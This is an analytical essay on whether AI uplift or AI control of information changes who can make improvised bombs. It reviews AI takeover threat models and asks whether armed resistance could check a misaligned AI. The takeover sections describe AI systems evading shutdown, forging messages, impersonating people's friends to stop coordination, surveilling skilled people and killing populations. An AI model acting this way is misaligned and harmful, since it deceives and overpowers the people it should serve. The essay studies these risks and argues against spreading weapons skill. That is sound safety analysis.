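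The trial also gives a rough upper limit on what AI refusals could achieve. Hong and colleagues used models with their safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, switched off. If full access to AI barely changes how many people finish a task, refusing to help cannot stop many of them. The plausible benefit of refusal was therefore small for these models and these novices, and it grows as models become better teachers. But developers can enforce refusals only on systems they control, and anyone who downloads an open model can run it without a company monitoring its use.

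### Attackers who consulted chatbots

A few attackers are known to have used chatbots while preparing. On 1 January 2025 a soldier in the US Army's special forces shot himself in a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Las Vegas hotel, and the vehicle exploded, causing minor injuries to seven other people. Police concluded that he had used ChatGPT in his planning. In May 2025 a bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killed the bomber and injured four others. Federal investigators said that he had consulted an AI chat program. They also accused another man of supplying the bomber with materials, and said the two had experimented together months earlier.

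The Las Vegas and Palm Springs devices both went off, but neither case shows that a chatbot supplied skill the attacker lacked. The Las Vegas attacker had years of military experience, and the Palm Springs bomber had apparently practised with a partner. Investigators can tell from a phone or computer that a man consulted a chatbot, but not whether he would have failed without it.

Chatbots may also influence attackers without teaching them anything. Police arrested Jaswant Singh Chail with a crossbow at Windsor Castle on Christmas Day 2021. He had confided his plan to kill Queen Elizabeth to a chatbot that he treated as a girlfriend. If the chatbot contributed anything, it probably strengthened his resolve.

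More attackers are likely to consult chatbots, whether or not chatbots make anyone more capable. Benson observed that it would be strange if terrorists did not use the Internet when everybody else does, and the same now applies to AI. Counting attackers who consulted a chatbot will therefore reveal little about how well chatbots teach. Better evidence would be a rise in untrained attackers' success rate above the roughly 55 percent in Benda and Doctor's cases.

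## What an AI that controls information could and could not prevent

Every government discussed so far controlled only part of what its people read and whom they could talk to. A misaligned AI that ran most communication could control much more. Writers on AI takeover disagree about what defeat would look like, and few consider how people might resist afterwards.

In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky argues that AI systems no cleverer than people could defeat humanity by sheer numbers. He assumes the computing power used to create the first human-level AI could then run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. The copies could earn money, recruit human allies and build military equipment somewhere safe from shutdown. By defeat he means everyone could be "killed, enslaved or forcibly contained", and he excludes milder harms such as making people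 less informed. He considers whether humans could attack or switch off the servers before being defeated, but not what humans could do afterwards.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how humanity could be defeated without a war. In its scenario, AI replaces people in the economy, government and culture because it does the work better or more cheaply, and people lose their influence as they stop being needed. No AI has to plan this. The paper discusses resistance more directly than Karnofsky does, calling revolution the population's last resort and arguing that the threat of it restrains governments. Even a totalitarian state needs people in its security forces, who can refuse orders. Machines could replace them, and a state with advanced AI might predict unrest and stop it before it had any effect.

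*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) includes armed resistance in one of its stories about human extinction. Robots take over most work and much of politics around 2030, and solar panels replace farmland. Some people turn to violent protest, the machines quickly kill them, and most of the others starve. Critch and Tsimerman wrote the story as an illustration for people who ask how extinction could happen, so it is not evidence that resistance would fail.

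*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson et al., 2025) is about how a small group could use AI to seize power. A commenter on the post argued that such a coup would also make it very easy for a misaligned AI to take power for itself, because the plotters would have to trust the AI to carry out the coup and couldn't easily use other people to control it.

More recent work suggests that much remains open. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of the gradual scenarios, notes that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. A long strike or a revolt could interrupt that progress, so these scenarios need a reason why neither would happen. Gruetzemacher (2026) writes in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* that researchers have extensively studied how to prevent a loss of control but have done very little work on what to do once an AI is out of control.

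### Whether there would be anyone left to subdue

An AI has to restrain people only if it has left them alive. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that a takeover would have a 25 percent chance of killing everyone. If it didn't, he expects about 35 percent of people would die, so the expected toll is roughly half of humanity. He describes the notes as low-effort and the subject as very speculative.

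Much of his estimate depends on whether the AI would care about people even slightly. He thinks an AI that did not care, and had no outside reason to keep people alive, would kill them as a side effect of industrial expansion. But sparing them would probably delay that expansion by less than a month, so a very weak motive could be enough. He puts the chance that such a motive exists and suffices at about 70 percent. One reader replied that the chance of the AI caring even a little was at most 10 to 15 percent. If the reader is right, a subdued population is unlikely to exist, so what it could build matters little.

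Greenblatt also gives a reason to doubt that armed resistance would help the survivors. An AI that people can still threaten may be safer if it kills most of them. A resistance strong enough to worry the AI could therefore provoke the mass killing it had so far avoided, although an AI that still needs human allies has a reason to hold back.

### From scarce skill to a population that cannot resist

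Suppose the AI leaves most people alive and wants to keep them from fighting back. Four more premises can extend the argument from skill to this case.

1. Know-how passes mostly through channels that the AI controls.
2. The AI can identify skilled people better than any state can.
3. Without practice, the stock of skill shrinks.
4. A resistance without improvised weapons will fail.

The conclusion is that an AI could make armed resistance hopeless by controlling information, with little need for violence. The fourth premise is about the whole conflict, not just the supply of bombs, so it could be false even if the AI stopped every bomb.

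### Know-how outside the AI's channels

A beginner today would probably start with a video, a text or a chatbot, and an AI that ran the networks could block all three. Without videos and texts, presumably fewer of the novices in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial would have learned to grow cells.

But an AI cannot delete what people already know, and it cannot easily stop them from teaching others in person. This objection is especially awkward because it follows from the argument that skill is the limit on improvised weapons. If the important knowledge is tacit, written instructions convey it badly, so blocking them achieves little. Blocking them matters more if they convey it well, but then skilled people were never very scarce, and many will have read the instructions before the AI took over.

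The extended argument is strongest for relational knowledge, which experts could put into words, because an AI that controlled all remote teaching could withhold it. People with no experienced maker nearby would lose the most.

Even a large drop in the number of new makers might not last. Suppose blocking texts and distant teachers leaves a group with a tenth of the makers it would otherwise have had. If each maker can train one apprentice in person every six months, and nobody removes them, the group makes up the difference in about 20 months. An AI that only controls information could not prevent this, because that would require removing the makers or keeping people from meeting.

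### Finding skilled people

An AI would have far more attention available than any police force. Karnofsky's assumptions imply roughly 300 million copies of it, or one for every 26 people alive. The copies could read all the military records and employment files, which would already list many of the people with relevant training.

An AI that controlled only information could read only what somebody or something had recorded. Two people who talk in a field without their phones leave no record for it to analyse. To hear them, the AI would need sensors in places that now have none, and to stop them, it would need machines or police that could reach the field. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to bring pervasive surveillance and capable autonomous military units. An AI with these would control much more than information, and its power to prevent resistance would come mostly from them.

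Skill would also be a poor guide to who intends to fight. Most engineers, soldiers and electricians would be harmless, so locking them all up could turn people against the AI, as internment turned people against the British army in Northern Ireland.

Locking up engineers would also remove people the AI might need. If it depended on human mechanics, it could not treat all of them as enemies. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, one speaker describes sidewalk delivery robots he saw at a university six years earlier, which worked so well that he expected them to be everywhere soon. The company has grown a great deal since, but the robots are still not everywhere, and he suspects this is partly because of the human labour needed to maintain them. This is only one person's guess, and it concerns a simple machine.

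Denying people skill would therefore make the difference in only a narrow range of cases. An AI with enough sensors and machines to prevent private lessons could probably stop an attack directly, so it would gain little from keeping people ignorant. An AI without them could not prevent the lessons. Denying skill matters most to an AI with capabilities between these two, and it might not stay at that level for long.

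### Whether the skill would die out

Suppose a society has 1,000 skilled people, spread evenly between the ages of 20 and 60. If nobody else learned their skills, only 250 of them would still be under 60 after thirty years, even if none had died. Those 250 would also be out of practice. American weapons designers lost some of their judgement during a pause of only three years. But if each of the 1,000 taught one younger person at some point in those thirty years, the total would not fall.

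Ordinary work would also slow the decline, because tradespeople would keep up some of the habits that a bomb-maker needs. The society would lose its experienced bomb-makers long before it lost the tradespeople who could most easily replace them.

The AI might even train those people itself. An interview by Luisa Rodriguez describes how a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than people, might quickly build a robot economy, with an intermediate step in which it coaches unskilled workers through construction tasks over their phones. If coaching works that well, the workers will also get months of supervised practice with tools. The AI could choose what to teach them, but not control which of their new skills they used outside work.

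This supply would end if robots took over the work, because young people would have no trade to learn. The premise that skill shrinks would then be much more plausible, but the decline would still take decades, as the last generation of tradespeople grew old.

### Whether bombs would decide the outcome

Improvised bombs killed around 3,000 American soldiers during the long wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, but they did not destroy the army. They probably mattered mainly because people at home had to decide whether the wars were worth those deaths. An AI that lost only machines would not have to answer to bereaved families or voters.

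Equipment losses would be much easier to bear. Afghan insurgents planted about 750 devices a month, and 46 percent exploded. Even if every explosion had destroyed one of Shell's $525,000 vehicles, the losses would have cost about $2.2 billion a year. The United States was already spending almost twice that on research into countermeasures. In Karnofsky's scenario, the AI systems could have an economy at least as large as the human one, so losses on this scale would barely affect them.

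An AI that ruled through human allies would be more vulnerable, because those allies could become discouraged and change sides. Karnofsky expects AI systems to recruit such people through threats, deception or promises of good treatment later. Their loyalty would probably depend on who they thought was winning. Their support is the closest equivalent in these scenarios to public opinion at home, but it would matter only while the AI still needed them.

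People can also resist without weapons, by refusing to work. The AI systems Karnofsky describes need property, factories and equipment, and people would initially run much of this for them. Kulveit and colleagues similarly argue that governments have always relied on their citizens for taxes, labour and soldiers. They note that labour's share of American output has stayed at around 60 percent for over a century. That is roughly how much an employer or a state would lose if everybody stopped working, and no bombing campaign discussed here caused losses close to that.

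A general strike is hard to organise, and an AI that controlled communication could make it harder. It might also starve the strikers. Workers lose their leverage once machines can do their work, and Kulveit and colleagues expect unions to lose their power in this way. They compare this to states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and so have less reason to listen to them. But strikes require no rare skill, so an AI that stopped every bomb would still have to deal with strikes for as long as it needed workers.

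### Two imagined societies

What an AI could prevent depends heavily on how long it has been in control, as two hypothetical societies show. An AI has just subdued the first, which has many veterans and tradespeople. The second has lived under AI control for thirty years. The table splits the second society into two versions because the answer also depends heavily on whether people still work.

| | Newly subdued | Thirty years on, people still work | Thirty years on, machines do the work |
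|---|---|---|---|
| People with relevant skills | Many, some recently in practice | Few experienced makers, many tradespeople | Very few, mostly old |
| Effect of blocking instructions | Small | Moderate | Large |
| Power of refusing to work | Considerable | Some | Almost none |
| Physical force at the AI's disposal | Perhaps limited | Probably large | Probably overwhelming |

In the new society, blocking instructions would hardly affect the supply of bombs. Suppose the society has 21,000 engineers and the AI closely watches nine out of ten. The other 2,100 would still be nearly three times the higher estimate of how many bomb-makers the Afghan insurgency needed. Most would never join a resistance, and most would need practice, but the society also has veterans.

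People who wanted to revolt would have much more trouble finding one another if an AI controlled their information. A veteran who wants to fight needs to know whom to trust and whether others will join him, which he would normally learn from conversations and the news. If the AI can forge messages or pose as his friends, he may conclude that he is alone when thousands of others feel as he does. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI influence over culture to make it harder for people to coordinate, and Gohdes's explanation of the killings during Syria's Internet blackouts also fits this. An AI might therefore prevent an uprising by controlling information even if many people knew how to make weapons.

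After thirty years, few people in the older society might want to rebel. Anyone under 30 would have grown up with news, teachers and perhaps companions that the AI supplied. Kulveit and colleagues worry about systems that could reliably override human judgement. Nobody knows whether such systems are possible, and people have rebelled against governments that controlled their schools and newspapers. But if such a system worked, it would remove the motive to resist, and the shortage of bomb-making skill would make no difference.

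If the people of the older society rebelled, their first bombs would probably fail often and kill some of their makers. Those who still worked with tools would improve faster than those who had never used them. The rebels might also lack materials, because an AI that ran the economy for three decades would control what people could buy as well as what they could read. An observer who saw no bombs could not tell whether the people lacked skill, materials, trust or the wish to fight.

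In the scenario where machines do all the work, controlling information would finally make skilled people rare. But the same automation would also end the AI's need for human workers and probably give it enough machines to defeat an uprising by well-armed experts. Controlling information would therefore work least well at the start, when the AI was most vulnerable.

The argument would be stronger if the AI took over a society that had already automated most of its work and forgotten most of its trades. Kulveit and colleagues describe something close to this, in which firms and individuals stop investing in skills they expect machines to replace. The thirty years could then pass before anybody noticed a takeover was under way.

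### Whether armed resistance is a safeguard

Scarce skill would not reliably keep a newly defeated population from making bombs, but people still could not count on armed resistance as a safeguard. Those who could resist might be dead, unable to organise, or facing machines that their weapons could not seriously damage. If they did become a threat, the AI might kill many more of them.

One argument for valuing the capacity to resist is that fear of an uprising can restrain a government even if nobody rebels. People planning a coup with AI might likewise hesitate if they expected years of fighting. Automated armies and police would remove that fear, which is a reason to worry about them. The prospect of a long insurgency is a much weaker reason to expect a misaligned AI to hesitate, because it would have less to fear if it did not mind losing machines or killing people.

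Spreading weapons skill now as insurance, as some people might still want to do, would cause harm immediately. Of the about 22 bomb attacks that Americans launched in Benda and Doctor's cases, about 12 succeeded. If the attackers had been skilled enough to cut the failure rate to 10 percent, about 20 would have succeeded, even with no additional attackers. Skilled plotters would also have less need to ask strangers for help, which is how undercover officers meet many of them. If a tenth of the 88 foiled plots had gone ahead for that reason, also with a 10 percent failure rate, there would have been about eight more successful bombings. Wider training would probably create new attackers too, and some trainees would die in accidents.

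The benefit would come only after a takeover, and only if four further conditions held. Large numbers of people would have to survive, and the AI would have to lack the physical means to stop them. A shortage of skill would have to be what held them back, though newly subdued societies would probably have plenty of it already. Their bombs would also have to improve the AI's behaviour rather than provoke it. If each condition had a 50 percent chance of holding, independent of the others, all four would hold in about 6 percent of takeovers. These odds are invented, but it is hard to get a high combined probability without being confident about all four conditions.

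If armed resistance is about as likely to provoke killing as to prevent it, the training's small chance of affecting humanity's future could easily be a chance of making it worse. That small chance is therefore not a good reason to provide the training, even for someone who believes that humanity's whole future is at stake. More successful bombings would also give governments a reason to build the surveillance and automated security forces that Kulveit and colleagues fear, and an AI that later took over would inherit both.

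Measures that work before a takeover avoid most of these problems. One is to keep people in jobs where their refusal would still matter, such as in the army and the police, though Kulveit and colleagues warn that states will face strong competitive pressure to automate those jobs. Another is to prepare for an AI that escapes control but has not yet taken over. Gruetzemacher proposes automatic cut-offs for accidental losses of control, and a response that escalates in stages when the AI is actively working against its operators.

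Governments could also track how quickly people are losing leverage. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of national output separately from the shares of labour and capital, and counting the major corporate decisions made mostly by AI systems. If those figures rose steeply, people would have some warning while a strike, a vote or a soldier's refusal could still change the outcome.
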